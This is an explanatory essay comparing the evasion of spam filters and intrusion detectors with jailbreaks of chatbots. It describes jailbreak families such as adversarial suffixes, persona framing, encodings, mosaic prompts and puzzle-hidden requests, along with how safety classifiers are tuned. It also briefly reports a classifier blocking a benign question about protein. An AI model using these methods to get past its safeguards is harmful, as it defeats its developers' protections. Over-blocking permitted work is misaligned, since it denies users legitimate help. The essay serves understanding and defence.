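# Evasion of spam filters and intrusion detectors as a precedent for language-model jailbreaks

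## Spam filters, intrusion detectors and language-model safeguards

An evasion attack gets an input past an automated detector by changing the input without altering the detector. In the 2000s, spammers evaded email filters by padding their advertisements with words common in ordinary letters. Around the same time, security researchers worked out how an intruder could make a break-in look like the routine activity of the program under attack. People who try to get forbidden help from a chatbot now face newer detectors, and some of their methods resemble these earlier ones. They add extra text, replace telltale words, or put the request inside a story.

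The research literature already connects evasion of spam filters with attacks on chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists work from 2004 on spam filters among the early demonstrations of evasion. But it covers attacks on classifiers and attacks on chatbots in separate chapters, and draws the parallel most directly for attacks that rely on automated search. How far the parallel extends to other attacks depends on what the detectors compute.

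### Scores and thresholds

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block", using measurable properties called features. For an email, a feature might be the presence of a particular word or a detail of the header. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) attacked filters that had just under 290,000 features. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights to get a score and classifies the email as spam if the score is above a threshold.

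In a naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind at the time, the weights come from counting:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + sum over features of log [P(feature | spam) / P(feature | legitimate)]

The first term reflects the share of incoming mail that is spam. Each later term compares a feature's frequency in spam with its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter is "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption is false for real mail, but it reduces the evidence to a simple sum. Lowd and Meek also tested a maximum entropy filter, which fits its weights directly to distinguish spam from legitimate mail and has the same form, a list of weights and a threshold.

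Suppose, with invented weights, that "refinance" adds 2.0 to a message's spam score, "rates" adds 0.9 and "tonight" adds 0.4, and that the blocking threshold is 2.5. An advertisement with all three words scores 3.3, and the filter blocks it. If the sender appends "minutes" (−0.5) and "regards" (−0.6), the score drops to 2.2 and the message goes through with its sales pitch intact. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 would catch the padded version, but it would also block a genuine bank letter that contains "refinance" and "regards" and scores 1.4.

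A filter makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless input and a false negative, or miss, when it lets a harmful one through. As long as the scores of harmful and harmless inputs overlap, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers usually hold the false positive rate fixed when they compare filters. Lowd and Meek fixed theirs at 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to mislabelled messages. They also briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to defeat, as expected, since a more lenient threshold means a spammer does not have to lower a message's score as much. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calibrated the chatbot classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of real conversations. This figure is not quite equivalent to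 Lowd and Meek's because it includes correct refusals, but the newer classifiers clearly have to operate with far fewer false alarms.

Where a miss could be very costly, a developer may accept more of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that are probably benign and that the classifiers block anyway, so that a slightly disguised harmful request still falls on the wrong side of the line. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills, the company made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch. Users noticed. A writer for a newsletter, in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, asked the model "What is protein?" and the filter switched the conversation to a weaker model. (It no longer does so for that question.)

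Retraining is the other way to reduce false positives, because it changes the scores and may move those of the two groups further apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data and retrained the classifier, after which biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no miss rate, so some of the gain may come from a shift in the threshold. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic combined a wider margin in cybersecurity with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, which shifting the threshold alone could not achieve.

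### What the detectors guard

A statistical spam filter learns from mail that people have already sorted. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on half a million messages that volunteer Hotmail users had marked as spam or legitimate.

A host intrusion detector runs on the computer it monitors. To open a file, use the network or start another program, a program must send the operating system a request, known as a system call. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, use a scheme by Forrest and colleagues as their typical example. The detector first records a program's calls while nobody is attacking it, and stores every sequence of six consecutive calls in a database. It then counts the six-call sequences in the program's new activity that are missing from the database, and uses this count as its score. A mail program that suddenly writes to a file, starts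 listening for network connections and launches a copy of itself will produce several missing sequences.

Such a detector is trained only on normal behaviour, so an alarm means that something is unusual, not necessarily harmful. The alarm also comes late, because taking over a program often involves no system call, and the detector can catch the intrusion only once the program starts to do damage. Almost all detectors of this type ignored the arguments of a call, so they could not distinguish opening a shared library from opening the password file.

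A developer can protect a chatbot by training its underlying language model or by adding safeguards outside the model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, so the same network that would have written the answer writes the refusal. Training is no longer limited to teaching the model to either comply or refuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to "safe-completions", a form of training based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the user's intent seems good or bad. A model trained this way may explain a dual-use subject in general terms but leave out the operational detail.

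Refusal training doesn't involve setting a numerical threshold, but measurements show the same trade-off between needless refusals and unsafe responses. In the biology tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol avoided needless refusals in 98.9% of benign cases, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but gave a safe response in 94.3% of severe cases, down from 95.8%. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on both counts on a wider set of difficult requests, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), much as a retrained filter can. OpenAI also trained in something close to an adjustable threshold, which lets it make Astra's refusal boundary more conservative for users it considers high-risk.

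A safety classifier is a separate system that scores a model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The output classifier runs while the model is writing. After each token (a word or fragment of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request, because an answer full of innocent-sounding substitutes for harmful terms can look harmless by itself.

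One part of their final system is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on its way to each word) and compares it with a threshold. A spam engineer in 2005 would have recognized the arithmetic, but the spam filter's features were words, which a sender could add at will. An attacker can influence the activations only indirectly, through the text's effect on the network.

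Developers use both kinds of protection together, and OpenAI trains them separately so that their failures are less likely to coincide. As a result, the meaning of "jailbreak" varies. In its system card, OpenAI uses the word for prompts that get around refusal training, and it runs its main jailbreak test on the model without the production classifiers. Anthropic uses it for unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards in general. The broader sense is more useful for a comparison with spam and intrusion, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which layers were active. In one automated test by Sharma and colleagues, a system refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without classifiers and over 95% with them.

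### Passing the filter with a working payload

Evasion happens while the detector is in use, and the attacker controls only the input. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data the detector learns from. Prompt injection typically hides instructions in material, such as a web page, that a model reads on behalf of an unsuspecting user. Willison (2024) kept seeing people use the term when they meant jailbreaking.

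An evader's input must score below the threshold while its payload still works. The payload is whatever the attacker needs to preserve to gain anything, such as a sales pitch, a damaging series of system calls or a harmful request. Either condition is trivial to meet alone. A spammer could get a friendly note about the weather past most filters, and an intruder who does nothing raises no alarm. Wagner and Soto frame the problem this way, with an attacker who already has a malicious sequence of actions and wants to run it undetected.

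Whether a disguised payload still works depends on who or what receives it. Spam is meant for a person, who can skip a paragraph of irrelevant words and easily read a misspelled product name. An intruder's payload goes to the operating system, where a garbled system call fails. But a valid call does the same thing regardless of the harmless calls around it, so the intruder can add plenty of filler.

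In a jailbreak, the recipient is the guarded model, which must understand the request well enough to answer it. A model that can follow more kinds of disguised language therefore gives the attacker more disguises to choose from. Against a safety classifier, the attacker can look for a request that the classifier misses but the model can answer, and the classifier is usually the smaller of the two systems. With refusal training, unlike with a spam filter or intrusion detector, the same network must fail to treat the request as forbidden and still carry it out.

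A jailbreak must also produce an answer that gets past any classifier on the output and is useful to the person who asked. If the model replies in code words, that person must be able to decode them.

### The families of attack

A good-word attack adds words typical of legitimate mail to a spam message until its total score falls below the filter's threshold, for example by appending a gardening club's minutes to a mortgage advertisement. Lowd and Meek distinguish passive attacks, in which the spammer guesses good words without feedback from the filter, from active attacks, in which the spammer sends test messages and sees which get through. Active attacks produce better word lists but require access to the filter as a user. Public chatbots give that kind of access to anyone with an account, and a refusal shows the attacker that a prompt failed.

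In a mimicry attack, the intruder arranges a harmful sequence of actions to match the normal behaviour a detector has learned. If two system calls never occur side by side in normal use, the intruder can put harmless calls between them, such as opening a file and closing it again, until every short run of calls looks ordinary. Wagner and Soto use the term "no-ops" for these fillers.

Obfuscation means rewriting a request or an answer so that the intended reader recognises it but the filter does not. Lowd and Meek's example is "vi@gra", which spammers adopted once filters had learned the correct spelling. A user could do the same with a chatbot by asking for a soup recipe in Pig Latin, or by agreeing beforehand that "umbrella" means "onion".

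An adversarial suffix is text, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make the model less likely to refuse. For example, a request for a limerick might be followed by word fragments and stray punctuation that no person would write. The search may keep such a suffix because it makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

Persona framing wraps the request in a role, a story or a claimed purpose, such as asking a ship's cook in the age of sail for a bread recipe. Vassilev and colleagues say role-play works because the model's tendency to follow instructions and take on characters conflicts with its safety training. They say encodings and odd spellings work because the model learned to read many more kinds of text than its safety training covered, so it can understand a disguised request that it has not learned to refuse.

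Unlike jailbreaks that work for a single question, a universal jailbreak works for most harmful requests in a domain. Sharma and colleagues worry about universal jailbreaks most because one would help someone without expertise complete every step of a long process. Good-word lists are similarly reusable against spam filters that add up word weights, because the same words lower the score of any message.

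A good-word attack on a spam filter and an adversarial suffix on a language model both add text unrelated to the payload, but they may succeed for entirely different reasons. The good words work because their negative weights cancel the positive weights of the spam words, whereas words have no fixed weights in a language model. Persona framing also resembles a mimicry attack on an intrusion detector, since both surround the harmful part with ordinary activity. However, an operating system runs a given call the same way whatever calls surround it, while a model playing a role may write a different answer. Each pair of old and new attacks therefore has to be tested to see whether both exploit the same weakness. Only if they do is a defense's success against spam or intrusions a reason to expect it to work for chatbots.

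## Theory of when a disguised attack can pass and still work

Under the naive Bayes formula, a word that appears in 7.4% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail gets a weight equal to the natural logarithm of 7.4, or about 2.0. With invented frequencies, and assuming that half of all mail is spam so that the first term of the formula is zero, the padded mortgage advertisement adds up like this:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Weight | Running score |
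|---|---|---|---|---|
| refinance | 7.4% | 1% | +2.0 | 2.0 |
| rates | 4.9% | 2% | +0.9 | 2.9 |
| tonight | 3% | 2% | +0.4 | 3.3 |
| minutes | 3% | 5% | −0.5 | 2.8 |
| regards | 11% | 20% | −0.6 | 2.2 |

With the threshold at 2.5, the spammer needs both added words to get the message through. Because the filter only adds, the score splits cleanly in two:

score(message) = score(payload) + score(padding)

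The payload contributes 3.3 with or without the padding. The padding only offsets the evidence against the sales pitch with evidence of another kind.

If a filter ignored negative weights, padding would achieve nothing, but the filter would also block some legitimate mail. A bank's letter containing "refinance", "rates" and "regards", for example, would score 2.9 instead of 2.3 and no longer pass.

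### The price of a disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) turned this arithmetic into a game between a spammer and a filter's owner. The spammer's payoff falls with every word changed and rises by a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through. The owner gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes.

The threshold for blocking a message depends on how much the filter's owner loses from each kind of error. In the tests by Dalvi and colleagues, a correct decision scored 1 point, a missed spam message scored −1, and a blocked legitimate message scored −10, −100 or −1,000. A filter that maximises expected points should then block a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5, 50.5 or 500.5 to one, respectively. The spammer has to lower the message's score to that threshold.

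The spammer's best reply is the cheapest set of changes that gets the message past the filter, provided it costs less than the spammer stands to earn. Finding that set is as hard in general as the knapsack problem (choosing items of different weights and values to fill a bag), though fast algorithms give good approximations. If the spammer can only add words, and each costs the same, the spammer can simply start with the word that lowers the spam score most and work down the list. This method was tested on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, with up to 20 words added to each spam message. At the lowest penalty for false positives, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the original spam messages and all 481 of the padded ones.

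They then built a filter that takes the spammer's strategy into account. For each incoming message, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that the spammer would have turned into this one. A spammer who adds as few words as possible stops as soon as the message can pass, so the disguised message scores just under the threshold, and removing any added word would push it back over. The new filter missed 93 padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 messages compared with the ordinary filter's 408.

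This recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs, and that the spammer knows the original filter perfectly but does not suspect that the owner has replaced it. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would no longer fit the pattern. Over several rounds, the word-adding game did not reach a stable state. Good words became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail. The spammer then dropped them, they became rare in spam, and the next retraining made them good words again.

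Real spammers do not have a list of the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, a companion to their paper on good words, assume that the attacker can only send messages and see whether each one gets through. The attacker starts with an ideal message, which makes the best sales pitch, and with one example each of a blocked and an accepted message. Every departure from the ideal has a price:

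cost(message) = sum over features of price of feature × size of the change from the ideal message

Removing the product's name would damage the message more than removing most other words. In this model, an attack can therefore partly damage the payload, whereas a spammer who only adds words leaves it intact. The attacker wants the least damaged message that the filter accepts, and does not need to reconstruct the filter.

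Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can use test messages to find a small disguise that works against any filter that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. If the features vary continuously, the attacker can get as close to the smallest sufficient change as desired, and the number of test messages grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If each feature is a word that is either present or absent, and all changes count equally, the attacker can always find a message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. It can be computationally intractable to determine whether a particular word affects such a filter at all, but the attacker can find a small disguise without knowing this. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects the filter less than one might expect.

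In a simulation with real mail, excluding runs in which the search could not start, the method usually came within 17% of the lowest cost and never exceeded it by more than 50%. But the median number of test messages it used ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer who knew the domain could use far fewer. Even so, limiting test messages looks like a more useful defence here than secrecy.

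These guarantees hold only for linear filters. Lowd and Meek describe a nonlinear filter that accepts only two messages. An attacker who has the one further from what they want to send can find the closer one only by luck or by trying every possible message. Language models and most safety classifiers are not linear in the words they read, so the theorems do not guarantee that an attacker can always find a jailbreak close to the request they want to make. The theorems also do not cover the linear probe in Anthropic's classifiers, because they assume the attacker can set each feature directly.

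### Two sets and their overlap

Wagner and Soto compared two sets instead of using scores and prices. One set contains every sequence of system calls that the intrusion detector accepts, and the other contains every variant of the attack that still does the intended harm. An undetected attack is possible exactly when some sequence belongs to both sets.

For the detectors studied, a computer can check this. A finite-state machine can describe each set, and standard algorithms combine two such machines and search for a sequence that both accept. The search took less than a second.

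An empty overlap is reassuring only if the second set is complete, and that set tends to be larger than it looks. Almost any system call can serve as filler, because an intruder can make it with an invalid argument so that it fails and changes nothing. The detectors recorded that the program had made the call but not that the call had failed. The set also depends on which outcomes the intruder will accept. Wagner and Soto's first search with a real exploit found no overlap. They then changed the exploit's aim from opening an interactive session on the machine to planting a hidden administrator account, and the search succeeded.

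A detector receives only certain features of a behaviour, such as the order of the calls. If a harmful and a harmless sequence have identical features, the detector must accept both or block both, however it is trained and wherever its threshold is set. The defender can accept less, which blocks the harmful sequence along with harmless ones that resemble it, or observe more features to tell the two apart. Wagner and Soto recommended both keeping the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible and monitoring the arguments of calls and the errors they return. For the mortgage advertisement, the defender could accept less by lowering the threshold, or observe more by checking whether the gardening minutes have anything to do with the loan.

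Observing more also has a drawback, according to Inoue and Somayaji's *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* (2006). (Somayaji helped design the detector that Wagner and Soto had evaded.) A detector that learns from examples needs more of them as it distinguishes more kinds of behaviour, and any legitimate behaviour it has not yet encountered sets off an alarm. Designers can avoid those false alarms by working out the accepted set from the program's code instead of its past activity, but the detector then accepts everything the program can do, including the misuse of badly designed features.

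Inoue and Somayaji re-examined the attacks used in the first experiments on system-call detection, from 1996. Most of them exploited such features, and only one could reasonably have been turned into a mimicry attack. A detector redesigned to defeat mimicry could therefore miss more attacks overall. They preferred to combine several simple detectors, each monitoring something different. Intruders in the 1990s had little reason to use mimicry, so these proportions may not hold for intruders who know about the detector, but the trade-off between detail and training data does not depend on them.

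### What changes with a language model

For a chatbot, the sets naturally consist of exchanges, each a request together with its answer. The accepted set contains the exchanges in which the model answers and the classifiers let the answer through. The harmful set contains those in which the answer gives the user forbidden help that works. A universal jailbreak is a way of rewriting requests so that most of a domain's harmful exchanges are also accepted. The defender still has the same two options, and an exchange classifier lets the defender observe more.

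With a language model, the score no longer divides into separate parts, because how the model processes each word depends on the others. Added text can therefore change how the network represents the request itself. And no one can describe the harmful set with a finite-state machine and search it in under a second.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks are a harder problem than attacks on image classifiers because the attacker has a different goal. Someone attacking an image classifier might alter a picture of a cat slightly so that the classifier labels it a dog. The alteration has to be small, because replacing the cat with an actual dog would make "dog" the correct answer. A jailbreak aims for harmful outputs that a model should never produce, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may change the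 prompt in any way and to any extent. Without a limit on these changes, researchers cannot prove that a defence works for all of them, as they sometimes can for images, and they struggle to compare defences fairly.

The contrast with images is sound, but spam never had that limit either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they must preserve:

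- An indistinguishable change must escape the notice of a person who compares the result with the original.
- A content-preserving change may be obvious as long as the original content survives. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally can crop the picture, and the viewers won't mind.
- A non-suspicious input can be anything that looks genuine to a person, such as an advertisement with a hidden command for a voice assistant.
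- A content-constrained input can be anything at all that carries the payload.
- An unconstrained input has no such requirement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to the camera.

Gilmer and colleagues put spam and malware in the content-constrained group, and jailbreaks belong there too. They could not find a convincing real case in which an attacker needed an indistinguishable change, although much of the research on images assumed one. A jailbreak prompt doesn't have to look normal to a bystander, because the person who wrote it is also the one who reads the answer, and is as forgiving as the boxing fans. In this respect, the old work on spam is a closer precedent for jailbreaks than the much larger literature on images.

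Success is harder to define for a jailbreak than for spam. A spam message either reaches the inbox or does not, and Lowd and Meek could approximate its lost appeal with a penalty per word, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Early jailbreak studies searched the answer for set phrases, and later ones mostly asked another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that such judges may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even an innocuous one, and that an attack can fool the judge along with the defence. A developer could also build the judge into the defence and block whatever it flags, but the resulting perfect score would not show that the defence works.

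They also mention a trivial attack in which the user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful by any definition based only on the output, but the user gains nothing. Defining the harmful set by what the attacker gains, as Wagner and Soto did, excludes this case. It also makes success harder to measure, because someone has to establish whether the answer would have helped the attacker.

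Rando and colleagues doubt that jailbreaks are a much simpler problem than attacks on image classifiers, even though a language model only has to avoid certain outputs altogether, while a classifier must label some pictures "cat" and not others. They point out that people can express the same forbidden knowledge in many ways or split it into harmless questions. For a general-purpose assistant, forbidden outputs also often lie close to permitted ones, as the false alarms of biology classifiers show.

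It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attack method designed without considering the defence produces a recognisable kind of input. A defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker instead builds each input in response to the current defence, the defender has no fixed kind to learn, and a defence that looked strong against earlier samples may fail. The oscillating word weights in the spam game are a small example of this.

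### Limits claimed for filters

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) tried to prove that filters for language models must fail. Their three arguments apply to different filters.

The first concerns programs. Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Being harmless is such a property, so no filter can correctly classify every program that a user submits or a model writes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to computers with limited memory or inputs of limited length, but they cite malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. The theorem only rules out a filter that is always right. A filter could still be safe if it blocked every program it couldn't verify, though it would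 also block some harmless ones.

The argument about output filters does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any rewriting rule the user specifies, and that the user can reverse it. A text that is forbidden in plain English should then also be forbidden in code, since the user can decode it. But any permitted text, such as a soup recipe, could stand for a forbidden one under some code. A filter that has access only to the output, and not to the user's code, must therefore block everything or nothing.

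This is logically correct, but it assumes that any conceivable code might be in use. A real filter can take into account that most soup recipes contain no hidden message. Models also make mistakes with complicated rewriting rules, though Glukhov and colleagues expected tools for running code to reduce them. More importantly, they say that the strict result does not cover a filter that checks input and output together. If the user explained the code in the conversation, such a filter could use that explanation. They also left out methods that read the model's internal activations.

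Their third argument, which concerns what they call mosaic prompts, covers a wider range of filters. The user splits a forbidden task into harmless parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and puts the answers together. If a cake recipe were forbidden, one conversation could supply the batter, another the oven temperature and a third the icing. A filter that judges one exchange at a time cannot detect this, however capable it is, because no single exchange contains the payload. The user must know how the parts fit together, which excludes many novices, unless the model can be induced to explain that too. The two sets should therefore contain whole collections of exchanges, and observing more means linking a user's conversations. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures such as monitoring users and controlling access.

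The US standards institute, NIST, makes a more general claim. It has announced a proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against adaptive prompts. Because the claim concerns fixed guardrails, the institute concludes that developers must keep looking for weaknesses and repairing them, as spam filter operators do. The claim does not establish how long it takes to find a prompt that gets through, which determines how much effort an attack requires.

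*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a filter usually needs much less computation than the model it guards. Its main theorem uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a set amount of time no matter how many computers work on it, though the puzzle's creator has a shortcut. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, locks the key inside such a puzzle, and uses the resulting random-looking digits to choose between possible wordings of an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but a much faster filter does not. If the cryptographic assumption holds, the filter cannot tell the prompt from an ordinary one.

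The theorem establishes that there are some models no fast filter can protect in this way. The model in the proof was built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the contents. The paper admits that this behaviour is contrived, but replies that security flaws which first seemed artificial have led to real thefts. That is a fair reason to take the mechanism seriously, and it has a simpler counterpart in any disguise that a large model can decipher and a small classifier cannot. But the theorem does not give the odds of success against any model in use.

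Ball and colleagues extend the result in several directions, each time with different assumptions:

- Input filters fail even if they can run for any polynomial amount of time, which includes filters slower than the model. For this the model must cooperate with the attacker, by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key and decrypting what arrives. This describes a sabotaged or deceptive model better than a jailbroken one.
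- Filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too. If a hidden watermark would survive a certain kind of editing, so can a hidden instruction.
- Output filters can fail even with more computing power than the model. Here the authors construct both a model and a standard of harm, such that the harm in an answer is hidden behind a puzzle that no efficient filter can solve.

The result about outputs applies when nobody can tell from reading an answer what its consequences will be, as with a complex business plan. It fits the typical jailbreak poorly. A person who asks for instructions has to be able to follow them, so the harm cannot depend on a puzzle that nobody can solve.

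These results leave open whether a filter as capable as the model can stop an outside attacker. Such a filter has time to solve the puzzle in the main theorem, and the stronger result for input filters assumes that the model itself is treacherous. Ball and colleagues object that a developer with so capable a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make the filter trustworthy. These objections concern resources and trust, and don't prove that such a defense is impossible. A system that can only block has fewer ways to do harm than one that answers questions, so a developer might reasonably trust it sooner. A probe on the model's activations would also take less computation, because it uses what the large model has already computed. Ball and colleagues' conclusion doesn't cover such probes, since it concerns filters without access to the model's internals.

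Even a filter as capable as the model it guards would not be enough. In refusal training, the guard and the guarded model are the same network, with the same knowledge and computing time, yet jailbreaks still get past it. A filter may decode a disguised request correctly and still have learned the wrong boundary between what to allow and what to block.

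## Experiments on spam filters and intrusion detectors

In the spring of 2004, Lowd and Meek measured how many innocent words it takes to hide a real advertisement from a spam filter. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages from before May 1 and tested them on 10,000 from the following week. The test messages went to different users from the training messages, so a filter could not do well just by learning certain people's correspondence. At a false positive rate of 10%, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes.

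The two filters' weights are on different scales, so Lowd and Meek rescaled them. For each filter, they found the median score of the spam it blocked and defined the distance from that score down to the threshold as 1 unit. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 therefore moves the median message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

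### Guessing good words

The crudest passive attack, adding random dictionary words, backfired. The average dictionary word had a slightly positive weight in both filters, so padding made a message look more like spam. Lowd and Meek estimated that adding 132 random words would have doubled the median message's distance from the naive Bayes threshold. They cite the programmer John Graham-Cumming's explanation that most email was spam by then and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so a random word was more likely to indicate spam than legitimate email.

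Other disguises can also make an email more likely to be flagged. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined 386 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, gave higher spam scores to those whose HTML, the code that controls a message's layout, was malformed.

Common English words worked better than random ones, but the spammer needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, because many are common in spam too. Lowd and Meek's best guesses were words much more common in ordinary English than in a month's worth of archived spam. It took 112 such words to get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes when the sample of English was Reuters news articles from 1987. It took 149 for the maximum entropy filter when the sample was messages from USENET, an early system of online discussion groups.

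These two figures understate how many words a guesser would typically need, since each comes from whichever of four samples of English worked best against that filter. Evading the maximum entropy filter took 735 of the Reuters words, and evading naive Bayes took 257 of the USENET words. A spammer who did not know which filter was in use would have needed about 256 words from even the best single sample to evade either one. The counts are also extrapolated from the average weight of the words on each list.

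Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, padded spam with extra words and ran it through two publicly available filters. They made 1,000 versions of one short advertisement for anti-spyware software at each of seven lengths, with between 10 and 400 added words. With 100 common English words added, the filter SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 versions and marked the other 57 as "unsure". With 100 random dictionary words, it accepted none and marked 978 as "unsure". With 400 random words, it accepted 858.

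The other filter, CRM114, caught every version, and adding common words raised the spam score it assigned. A list of good words that defeats one filter may therefore fail against another, or even make detection more likely. Random words helped against SpamBayes, although they had failed in Graham-Cumming's tests. Wittel and Wu thought that the training mail or the way the filters compute their scores might explain the difference. They tested only one advertisement and say that a larger test is needed.

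### What feedback is worth

In Lowd and Meek's active attack, the spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds dictionary words to it one at a time and keeps the words that get it past the filter. In a slower version, the spammer also finds which of these words have the most negative weights by checking which can outweigh a typical spam word. Lowd and Meek ran each version 100 times against each filter, with a dictionary of 23,000 words.

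| Attack | Filter | Words needed | Average share of the needed shift per word | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best sample of English | Naive Bayes | 112 | 0.9% | 0 |
| No feedback, best sample of English | Maximum entropy | 149 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Feedback, any good words | Naive Bayes | 59 | 1.7% | 3,083 |
| Feedback, any good words | Maximum entropy | 20 | 5.0% | 4,262 |
| Feedback, best good words | Naive Bayes | 29 | 3.4% | 61,982 |
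| Feedback, best good words | Maximum entropy | 9 | 11.1% | 68,987 |

An attacker who guessed words without feedback needed more of them to evade maximum entropy, the more accurate filter, than to evade naive Bayes. Feedback reversed this order. With the slower search, each word supplied on average 1/9 of the score change needed to evade maximum entropy, but only 1/29 of the change needed to evade naive Bayes.

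The reason is how each filter's weights are spread out. The average negative weight was almost the same in both, at −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy. But the most negative weight was −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy, so a single feature in the maximum entropy filter could supply nearly two-thirds of the shift. An attacker with feedback can search for these extreme weights, which guessing can't reliably find.

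Lowd and Meek checked this explanation by training another maximum entropy filter with a setting that holds the weights closer to zero. Attacks on it took 60% to 100% more words than attacks on the first, though still fewer than attacks on naive Bayes. They expected a stricter setting to make the filter more robust but less accurate on ordinary mail. Two filters are too few to establish that accurate filters are generally easier to fool, but a filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is clearly a poor guide to how well it will resist someone who can test it.

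The number of words that gets half the blocked spam through also understates the damage, because a spammer can add more. In a further test, Lowd and Meek took words at random from a list of 1,000 good ones and added them to each message until it passed or had 100 extra words. Naive Bayes then blocked 63% less spam than before if the list came from the quick search, and 87% less if it came from the slow one. The maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less in both cases. (Retraining on padded messages brought both filters back to about their original performance.)

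### Who can afford the test messages

Most of the benefit of feedback came early. Against naive Bayes, the first 3,083 test messages cut the number of added words from 112 to 59. Reducing it to 29 took almost 59,000 more messages, so a spammer who doesn't mind a longer message could stop early.

The more inboxes a filter guards, the more test messages a spammer can justify sending to find words that get spam past it. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test messages reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million emails through, since that is one test for every hundred deliveries. If the filter guards only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many, at ten per account. The spammer can save time by testing many words at once, or send fewer messages by testing only the most promising words.

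The filters in this study were shared, trained on the pooled mail of all the volunteers. An attacker gains more from each discovery when many people share a filter. Wittel and Wu similarly thought an attack by Graham-Cumming was impractical against a single user but possibly useful against a large group with the same filter configuration. Far more people share the safeguards of a public chatbot. If a universal jailbreak works on all their accounts, a long search for it can be worthwhile.

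A spammer without an account behind the filter can try to learn the result of each test from a web bug, a tiny remote image that notifies the sender when a person or program opens the message. Wittel and Wu point out that the notification doesn't reveal whether the filter marked the message as spam.

A defender could try to make the feedback unreliable by having the filter deliberately misclassify messages now and then. Lowd and Meek doubted that this would work in general. If the errors are random, the spammer can repeat each test and average the results, which takes more messages but gives the same information. Each deliberate error also puts a real message in the wrong folder.

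### An intrusion disguised offline

In their experiment, Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker knows how the detector works and can approximate its database of normal behaviour by watching the same software on similar machines. The attacker can then use a private copy of the detector to search for a way to disguise the attack, without sending any tests to the target or alerting anyone when an attempt fails.

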